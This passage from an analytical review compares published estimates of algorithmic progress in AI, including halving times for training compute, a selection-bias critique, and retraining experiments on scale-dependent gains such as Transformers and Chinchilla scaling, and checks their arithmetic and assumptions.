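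Progress was faster in translation, where the Transformer needed 61 times fewer operations than a design from three years earlier, a halving every six months. Hernandez and Brown reported that the operations needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet halved every 17 months, and they were surprised at how close this was to their 16 months for AlexNet. But the tenfold gain they list over four years implies a halving every 14 months.

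### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation to published ImageNet results instead. It predicts the share of images that a network labels correctly with its first guess:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D),  where  σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C and D both rise with the date. C also rises with the logarithm of training compute, and D with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both factors approach 1 as their inputs grow, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Comparing the effect of a year with the effect of more compute gave a halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The paper also expresses the gain as 101% a year, but this is a logarithmic rate, which corresponds to effective compute growing about 2.7-fold a year, not twofold.

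One reason Erdil and Besiroglu gave for finding a faster rate than Hernandez and Brown is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Older designs can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so newer methods save relatively little. But older designs may be unable to reach a hard target however much compute they use, which makes the apparent saving enormous. In their estimates, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.72 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% on the same benchmark halved every 0.67 months. Those rates are gains of 3-fold and about 250,000-fold a year.

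This is a good reason to distrust any rate based on a single score, but it explains only part of the gap. AlexNet's first guess was right for about 63% of images, which is close to the 60% target, and the halving time at that target was still only half the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown estimated.

Their second reason, better software libraries for GPUs, is weaker. A faster library does the same operations in less time, so it doesn't change the operation count. It would matter only for models whose compute researchers inferred from training time. Retraining probably explains some of the gap too, since a modern copy of an old network can benefit from later improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded such copies for that reason.

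They also estimated how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms. As with the SAT solvers, the estimate depends on whether the algorithm or the hardware changes first, so they averaged over every possible order (the Shapley value). Algorithms accounted for 25% to 71% of the improvement, depending on the pair of models compared. The share was generally lower for later pairs, as compute budgets grew.

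### The equation for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study whose first-named author is Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is the usual source for the rate of algorithmic progress in language models. It collected results from 2012 to 2023 for 231 models with enough published detail, then left out about 50 so that no paper supplied more than three. The equation it fitted amounts to

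L = A × N^(−α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

The first term is the error from having a model of limited size, and the second is the error from having limited training data.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a test text | From the record |
| N | Number of parameters, the values a model adjusts in training | From the record |
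| D | Size of the training dataset | From the record |
| Y, Y₀ | Publication date and a fixed reference year | From the record |
| A, B | Sizes of the two errors, fitted separately for each test text | Varies |
| α | How fast the first error falls as N grows | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) |
| β | How fast the second error falls as D grows | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) |
| a | Yearly fall in the first error at a fixed N | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) |
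| b | Yearly fall in the second error at a fixed D | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) |

The study's general equation also has a constant for the loss that no model could eliminate. The fitted version omits it because the data weren't enough to estimate it reliably.

A year of progress multiplies the second error by e^(−b). Multiplying the training data by e^(b/β) would have the same effect, so a year of progress is worth that much extra data. By the same reasoning, it is worth e^(a/α) times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply, and effective compute grows each year by

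e^(a/α + b/β) = e^(0.059 + 0.900) = 2.6.

This means the required compute halves every 8.7 months. The study's own figure is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 8.4 is the median from repeatedly refitting the equation to resampled data.

Almost all of the measured progress is in the data term, which would mean that researchers mainly learned to get more from each piece of text. The evidence for that split is poor, because neither of the separate rates, a and b, is statistically distinguishable from zero. When resampling makes one larger, it makes the other smaller, and only the combined rate is reliably positive.

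The study includes two other checks of its result. The ten equations that best predicted held-out results, among about 90 candidates, gave a combined median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. In the same data, the compute needed to match the performance of the model Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. An appendix incorrectly describes these savings as "between 5-fold and 100-fold less compute per year". Halving times of 6 to 15 months mean savings of 1.7- to 4-fold a year, so the larger figures must be totals over several years.

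Some of the gain may come from models reading more text at once, since a model that sees more of the preceding text usually predicts the next word better. The study roughly estimates that this effect lowered the loss by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. That still counts as progress, but a forecaster should not expect longer contexts to keep lowering the loss on the same test articles forever.

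### Is it 3 times a year?

People often cite the study for algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, but it also reports that algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, a factor of 22,000 is only 2.5 times a year. The two figures differ mostly because the 22,000 is measured from 2014, the year of the earliest model in the data with known training compute, and not from 2012.

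| Basis | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| 22,000 over eleven years, 2012 to 2023 | 2.5 |
| 22,000 over nine years, 2014 to 2023 | 3.0 |
| 22,000 over ten years, start of 2014 to end of 2023 | 2.7 |
| Halving every 8.4 months, main estimate | 2.7 |
| Halving every 7.8 months, ten best equations | 2.9 |

The study probably counted ten years, because the same passage says that physical compute doubled about every six months and grew about a million-fold, which takes 20 doublings, or ten years. Nine years at that rate would give only 260,000-fold growth. Counting ten years also makes the figure of 22,000 agree with the main halving time. The commonly cited 3 therefore seems to be 2.7 or 2.9 rounded up.

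Rounding matters little over one year, but over nine years a rate of 2.7 times a year compounds to about 7,600-fold, and 3 times a year to about 19,700-fold. The statistical uncertainty is far larger. The interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, or about 190-fold to 17 million-fold over nine years. The study includes the caveat that its data show no gain as large as 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating a fitted rate, and nobody trained a 2023 model with 1/22,000 of the compute that a 2014 design had needed.

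### When budgets and methods go together

Whitfill (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The fitted equation assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. Differences in their methods can bias the estimates because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how well their methods work. Differences unrelated to compute and data would do little harm.

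Whitfill's simplified case keeps only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε,

where ε measures how far a laboratory's methods are above or below the average for the date. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. Suppose the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods. The fit then credits data with some of the improvement that came from methods, which makes β too large and b too small. The rate of progress is b/β, so it comes out too low.

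Algorithmic progress looks too slow if the laboratories with better methods are also better funded, and too fast if they use less compute or data than their rivals. Whitfill plausibly suggests that they might use less because a company that can already release the leading model with a modest amount of data has little incentive to pay for more. He doesn't claim to know which pattern is more common.

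The bias could be large. Whitfill simulated models using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and set the true growth rate of data efficiency at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These are logarithmic rates, so a true gain of 1.6-fold a year was estimated as 1.2-fold in the first case and 2.5-fold in the second. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

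He also found a hint that the real bias makes progress look too fast. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 study. If b is correct and only β is wrong, the fit overstates the growth rate about ninefold. Dividing the growth rate by nine lowers the yearly factor from 2.7 to 2.7^(1/9), or 1.12, and lengthens the halving time from 8.4 months to 6.3 years. Algorithms would then have improved much more slowly than hardware.

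Whitfill called the ninefold figure a first pass, and his algebra shows that selection can't explain all of it. If the data grow at a logarithmic rate g, the average yearly fall in ln L is b + βg. Omitting ε changes how the fit divides this total between b and βg, but not the total. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.37 therefore means lowering b by 0.33g. The fitted b is only 0.036, so it would become negative if datasets grew by more than about 11% a year. A negative b would mean that methods had been getting worse. Training datasets grew far more between 2012 and 2023 than the threefold increase that 11% a year would have produced.

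At least part of the difference between 0.04 and 0.37 must have another cause. According to the study, about 80% of its models with known compute fall between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which small exponents are hard to distinguish from large ones. This explanation is a reason to doubt the ninefold figure, but it does not rule out a smaller bias in either direction.

Ho accepted most of the criticism. In his 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, he wrote that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories was "clearly false" and that Whitfill's argument was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He added that Whitfill had found a bug in the study's code, but that fixing it barely changed the results. With updated data, the study's 95% interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

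### Benchmark scores instead of loss

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a design that avoids part of Whitfill's problem. They began by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. Their formula for a model's result on a benchmark is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

with the same S-shaped function σ as in the vision study. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the published scores. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, and to follow progress after an individual benchmark becomes too easy.

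Next they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + q,

where q stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. The models in each generation share a training recipe, so a larger budget can't be mistaken for a better method. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

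e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9.

This rate is much faster than the 2024 study's, but just as uncertain. Each generation supplied only four models, and k is in the exponent, so small changes to it have large effects. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and about a 4-fold gain per year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and about a 20-fold gain. Across the three generations, the estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold per year. The method also applies one company's k to everyone else's models.

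Ho and colleagues got a higher rate, about 9× per year with a range of 3× to 40×, when they tracked the models with the highest q instead of those with the highest capability. The most capable model isn't always the most efficient, because a developer can also increase capability by spending more. Both estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Retraining older designs, the next kind of evidence, can test this assumption directly.

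### Catching up with existing models

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the well-known estimates, 16 to 60 times a year. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and is based on lines fitted to the models that set records for training efficiency.

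The 60 in the title is the top of the range. The median estimate was 16, according to Epoch AI's summary, and the author, Aaron Scher, made an overall guess of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. He arrived at 60 by giving more weight to higher capability levels, partly because developers rarely build or test very weak models anymore. The record therefore lacks recent models that would show how little compute a low capability now requires.

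The estimates of 16 and 3 times a year differ partly because the 2024 study excluded post-training. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and coauthor of the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress, though he disputed Scher's method. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the estimate found rates of 16 to 26 times a year reasonable for benchmark scores but thought they overstated real progress. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them for benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Later models are also more likely to have reasoning training, which Scher considered a genuine algorithmic improvement. But the comparison is less fair if the newer model needs much more computation to answer each question.

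Trend lines like these can be very unstable because there are so few models at each capability level. Ho cites one capability threshold that gave a 30,000-fold gain per year. In another case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as one month's progress gives an annual gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. Counting only the models that set records can also exaggerate the trend. As developers release more models, the lowest compute estimate at a given score will tend to fall even if the typical model is no more efficient, partly because some of the estimates are too low by chance.

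GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, provides a rough plausibility check. If algorithmic progress had cut the compute needed 60-fold each year, matching GPT-4 two years later would have taken 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could do in about five months. If the cut had been 3-fold each year, it would have taken 400 such chips the same time. In Ho's own example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho converts the difference into a 2- to 5-fold gain per year, which suggests a rate much nearer to 3-fold than 60-fold.

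### Better data and borrowed compute

None of these methods can separate a better algorithm from better training data. If a developer removes repetitive web pages and the model learns as much from half the text, the fitted equations show the same gain as if someone had invented a faster learning algorithm. The 2024 study lists this among its limitations.

Ho now thinks that most of the gain may come from data. An improvement of 10 times a year would amount to almost a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Yet the two designs are broadly similar, and he finds it hard to see how differences such as activating only part of the network for each token could account for a factor that large. Data changed much more over the same period, from loosely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and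 aimed at the tasks developers want a model to do well. Ho takes this argument largely from the researcher Beren Millidge, who also points to the effort companies put into data. The data supplier Surge AI, for example, had revenue of over a billion dollars.

Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves them. Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, gives more direct evidence of these savings. DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Counting that reduction as algorithmic progress would give a 33-fold gain.

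However, DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT. If BERT took 100 units of compute, the two together took 103, so a developer starting from nothing would have saved no compute. The 33-fold figure is right for someone who already has access to the larger model and wants to reproduce its abilities with little compute. It doesn't measure how much a fixed amount of compute could improve the best models, because distillation by itself doesn't produce a model more capable than the original. Training a small model on text generated by a larger one causes the same problem and is harder to detect in published records.

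The estimates differ in how they handle distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from the Rosetta Stone calculation, although they couldn't be sure about every model. MIRI's estimate concerns catch-up, and developers who are catching up can in practice learn from larger models. Ho isn't convinced that data explains all of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distillation and model-written data still found very fast progress.

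### Ho's estimate of 10 times a year

Ho's best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, is a personal judgment, and he wrote that it might change from day to day. It is meant to cover all of training, including post-training, for which there is very little public data. Ho found only one yearly rate for post-training, an informal, unexplained figure of 3× from Anthropic. Multiplying that by the 2024 study's 3× for pre-training gives 9×, close to Ho's 10×, but he doesn't derive his estimate this way, and the Anthropic figure would be weak evidence for it if he did.

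The main estimates count different things, as the table shows. The yearly factors for the first three come from converting halving times or totals.

| Estimate | Performance measure | What the gain includes | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | Network design and training method, on the same data | 1.7 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy, from 2012 | Algorithms, with the number of images counted separately | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
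| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on test texts, 2012–2023 | Pre-training methods and data quality | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 38 benchmarks | Methods and data, some post-training, no known distillation | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 38 benchmarks | The same | 9 | 3–40 |
| MIRI | Capability levels, 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including post-training | 16–60 | 2–200 for the author's guess of 20 |
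| Ho's 2026 judgment | Capability in general | All of training, including data | 10 | 2–50 |

Newer estimates include more kinds of improvement and use benchmarks that developers actively train for, so their higher numbers don't necessarily mean that progress has sped up. The 2024 study tested for acceleration within its own data and found a clear difference in the rate of progress only when it split the data at the start of 2017. Splitting at other dates showed little difference.

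Ho reasonably argues that progress of several times a year is credible because different methods all support it, but the estimates are less independent than their number suggests. Epoch AI's researchers contributed to every row of the table except the first and MIRI's, and Whitfill's objection applies in some form to nearly every estimate based on past models. Rates can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three that look almost the same: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, and the 3 times a year in *The Price of Progress*. The first measures pre-training compute and the last is based on the prices developers charge for using finished models, so neither can confirm the other.

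## What retraining older model designs shows

By training old and new designs at several sizes, researchers can test whether a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models to look for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported for 2012 to 2023. At small scale, they could account for a factor of less than 100. They attribute most of the rest to a few innovations that save proportionally more compute as training runs grow.

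### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation, which means removing one part of a system to measure its contribution. They swapped one feature of a current Transformer for an older alternative and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most features made little difference.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
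|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterward | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule that adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified form of rescaling | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Best schedule for the learning rate | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

Together, the changes that separate an LSTM from the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, but multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. The combined gain is smaller because innovations often fix the same problem. If two changes each halve the compute needed by preventing the same kind of instability, using both still only halves the compute. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate their combined effect.

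The 7.9 comes from lines fitted through many training runs, while individual training curves give 5.9. Either way, the total stays under 100 after including rough estimates from other research for innovations that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Those estimates are about 3-fold for better datasets, 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives 76.

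### A gap that widens with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained whole model designs at eight sizes each. These included the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory, and the Transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage directly. The team also built a "Retro Transformer", which reverses four improvements made after the Transformer was invented in 2017.

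Only the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer clearly became more valuable with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap between the modern and Retro Transformers stayed roughly constant, as did the gap between the two rules for adjusting parameters.

The reason is visible in the curves they fitted. For each design, the loss falls with training compute C according to

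loss = E + a × C^(−α),

where E is the loss that no model could eliminate. Setting the losses of the two designs equal gives the Transformer's gain over the LSTM:

gain = k × C^(α_Transformer / α_LSTM − 1),

where C is the Transformer's compute and k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain keeps growing for as long as the curves hold.

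Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain over large ranges of compute. The first version of the paper gave the modern Transformer an exponent of 0.094. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.0705, the gain would grow as the cube root of compute, or 215-fold over seven orders of magnitude. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075, only 6% higher, the gain would grow 59-fold over the same range.

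### Balancing model size and data

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained.

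Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss was correct,

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They inserted the N and D that Kaplan's advice gives for each budget, and then found the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best split. Their formula gives these gains:

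| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 times |
| 10^18 | 1.1 times |
| 10^20 | 1.2 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 times |
| 10^24 | 18 times |

The two recommendations are nearly the same around 10^19 FLOP and diverge above it. The first version also included a simpler approximation for budgets of about 10^23 FLOP and above, but it omits the term for model size and gives a gain of 3.0 at 10^23 instead of 7.3. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice exactly, so the real gain was smaller for those already using more data.

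### From 6,930 to 3,360

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, and the November 2026 revision gives 3,360-fold.

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM's extra compute at the easier loss | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
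| LSTM's extra compute at the better loss | 26 times | 29 times |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930 times | 3,360 times |
| Share of the logarithmic gain from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |
| Factor from those two changes | 2,700 | About 1,270 |
| Factor from everything else | 2.6 | About 2.6 |
| Yearly factor over 11 years | 2.23 | 2.09 |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. On that scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain is a factor of about 1,270, and the remaining 12% is a factor of about 2.6.

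The measured gaps grew in the revision, but the estimated total gain halved. Almost all of the reduction came from the extrapolated part, since the factor from everything else barely changed. If the gain from Chinchilla scaling is still 3.7-fold, the gain from replacing the LSTM fell from 725-fold to about 340-fold. The two changes still easily account for most of the gain, but the estimate of its size is clearly not robust.

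The revised abstract no longer gives a total and says that the results account for "the majority" of the 22,000-fold gain. That is true on a logarithmic scale, where 3,360 is 81% of the way to 22,000, but as a plain ratio it is 15%. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenization and many small innovations. The paper's rough estimates for data and tokenization multiply to 4.8, which would nearly close the gap. There may also be no gap, because the statistical range around the 22,000-fold estimate is far wider than a factor of 6.5.

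The first version also overstated the gap between its yearly rate and the older estimate. It compared its own 2.23 times a year with 2.83 times a year, the rate implied by an eight-month halving time. But a 22,000-fold total over 11 years is only 2.5 times a year, whereas 2.83 would compound to about 93,000-fold.

Several sources still use the old figures. The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930 and "close to 90%". Ho's newsletter essay uses the old gaps of 6.3 and 26. The *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which introduced the paper to the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the first version's conclusion that innovations with constant gains supplied less than 10% of progress up to 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses a 21,400-fold gain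 for 2017 to 2025.

Mixing figures from the versions creates a new error. Someone who took 3,360 for 2023 from the revision and 21,400 for 2025 from the first version would infer a 6.4-fold gain in two years, whereas the first version alone implies a 3.1-fold gain.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose a laboratory invents a new design and then makes no further discoveries for nine years. At 10^18 FLOP, the new design needs a tenth as much compute as the old one, and its advantage grows in proportion to the cube root of compute. The laboratory increases its training compute 4.2-fold a year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use. The new design also has one feature that doubles its efficiency at every scale.

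| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the old design | Gain over the new design without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 10 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 42 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 176 times | 2 times |
| 9 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 741 times | 2 times |

After year 0, the laboratory changed only the amount of compute. Measured against the old design, algorithmic efficiency still grew 61% a year for nine years, as smoothly as if researchers were making regular discoveries. If the laboratory had kept training at 10^18 FLOP, the gain over the old design would have stayed at a factor of 10. Measured against the new design without its extra feature, efficiency did not grow.

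Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. They assume a constant twofold efficiency gain over an ordinary Transformer, so efficiency grows 0% a year relative to that model. Relative to an LSTM, it grows about 63% a year. Both rates are correct for their reference algorithm, but a developer choosing what to build next would learn little from the 63%, because nobody is considering an LSTM.

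In the laboratory example, a 4.2-fold increase in training compute raises effective compute, measured against the old design, by a factor of 6.8 (4.2 × 1.61). The extra factor of 1.61 would disappear as soon as budgets stopped growing, although it looks like the result of research.

Forethought applied this reasoning to the paper's first version. At the compute of typical notable models, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold, a doubling every seven months. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, it was only 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months. Even the 13-month figure is misleading as a steady rate, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the single switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

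The first version claimed that algorithms had improved only 20-fold over a decade at 10^18 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. That doesn't fit its other results, which included a 26-fold gap at much lower compute. By Forethought's figure, algorithms improved far more over eight years than the 16-fold gain from Moore's law. The claim that algorithms improved more slowly than hardware at small scales is therefore doubtful at 10^18 FLOP, though it may hold for smaller runs.

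In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later estimated that progress with model size and data held fixed was about 1.6 times a year, or a doubling every 18 months. He considers this fairly close to the fixed-size gains in the earlier paper.

### How far the experiments can be stretched

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. This took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so reaching the 2023 comparison point of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means extrapolating over nearly five orders of magnitude. A 3,360-fold gain at that point means that an LSTM would need about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP to perform as well. That is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond these experiments and about twice the compute used to train GPT-4, so a direct test is unlikely.

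The comparison point is also far below the 2023 frontier, since GPT-4 used about 1,500 times as much compute. If the advantage over LSTMs kept growing as the cube root of compute, it would be about 11 times larger at GPT-4's scale. Even a perfect extrapolation would therefore give different figures for algorithmic progress "by 2023" at different amounts of compute.

The evidence is weaker for the LSTM than for the Transformer. The Transformer's exponent of 0.094 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from a separate study by Porian and colleagues, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale. They gave both designs the same amount of learning-rate tuning, yet removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change how it grows.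 Other researchers had long thought SGD was inherently much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until one group found settings that nearly eliminated the difference.

Training passages were 128 tokens long, and the LSTM could learn from connections across 32 tokens at a time. Longer passages might help or hurt the LSTM relative to the Transformer, so the measured gap may not apply to models that process whole documents.

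The paper covers data and post-training much less than network design. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, because a model's loss depends on which text it has to predict. Their threefold estimate comes from a study of common web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The researchers who ran that study claimed a tenfold gain for their own best dataset. Such gains may also depend on scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which argues that removing low-quality text helps small training runs but helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is better to filter nothing.

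The methods behind reasoning models, which cut the pre-training needed about tenfold, fall outside the period the paper covers. Forethought suspects that these methods work better at larger scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. But it found no conclusive evidence, and no experiment has measured how their gain changes with compute. The paper's 88% therefore applies to how well models predict text, not to everything that has made them more useful.

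### The case for larger gains from mixture of experts

Forethought argues that the paper understates scale dependence because it treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that find the gain grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, since the second estimates a larger one at a hundredth of the compute.

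Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the revised total from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. Replacing it with 20 would raise the total to 33,600, more than the 22,000 the paper set out to explain.

Gundlach and colleagues based their lower figure on several comparisons that gave both designs equal compute. One found slightly less than a twofold gain, and another found considerably less. A study that found a larger gain had not controlled for compute. In the revision, they accept that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may produce scale-dependent gains, but they date those gains to after 2023. That is a reasonable defense of the historical total, but Forethought's objection is strong against using the constant twofold gain to describe models from 2024 onward.

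### Sanderson's comparison

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues published a similar conclusion before Gundlach and colleagues did. They divided innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale. Using published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts. Their largest estimates for compute-independent innovations were about 1.7-fold.

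The Transformer estimate comes from translation systems published in 2017. For English to German, a small Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP outperformed an ensemble that took 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. (Sanderson and colleagues mislabel this comparison as English to French.) For English to French, a larger Transformer matched an ensemble that had taken 52 times as much compute. The 52-fold figure is reasonably close to the 91-fold gain over LSTMs that the first version of Gundlach's paper extrapolated for 2017, given that the two papers used different tasks and comparison models.

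The upper estimate for mixture of experts has much weaker support. It comes from dividing the 30.8 million GPU-hours that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model by the 2.8 million that DeepSeek-V3 took. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the chips differed and that DeepSeek-V3 included other improvements. One was training partly in shorter number formats, which reduces GPU-hours without reducing the number of operations. The ratio of 11 therefore includes gains that didn't come from mixture of experts.

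Sanderson and colleagues also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They measured how many steps each variant needed to match the final loss of an unmodified model of the same size. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Their classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
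| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The combined gain from supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half, from 3.5 to 1.8, when the model roughly doubled in size. The drop may have occurred because training stopped early, since a full run would have taken about 600,000 steps, but the result is not evidence of a constant gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an account by one of the coauthors, reports the 3.5 but not the 1.8, and gives the model's size as 165 million parameters.

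The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the unmodified model's 3.542. By the paper's definition, a variant that beats the target within 50,000 steps must have a gain of at least 1, but the paper lists sparse attention's gain as 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem. If the losses are right, both changes had already become helpful at 110 million parameters, which would support the paper's argument better than the printed gains do.

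The two papers differ on whether the gains from separate changes multiply when the changes are combined. At 50 million parameters, multiplying the separate gains from the last three changes gives a predicted gain of 3.65, close to the 3.48 that Sanderson and colleagues measured. Gundlach and colleagues measured little more than a third of the predicted gain, but they combined more changes, including the switch from LSTMs.

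If an innovation helps only at large scale, researchers may also need large experiments to discover it. Josephson argues that this gives companies with the most compute an advantage in research. He reports that the researcher Tom Davidson disagrees. Davidson thinks researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s. The Transformer is evidence for Davidson's view, because it was already far ahead of the LSTM in the smallest runs of Gundlach's experiments. But a researcher who tested sparse attention only at 50 million parameters would have had good reason to abandon it, which supports Josephson's argument.

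## Claims about the falling price of AI

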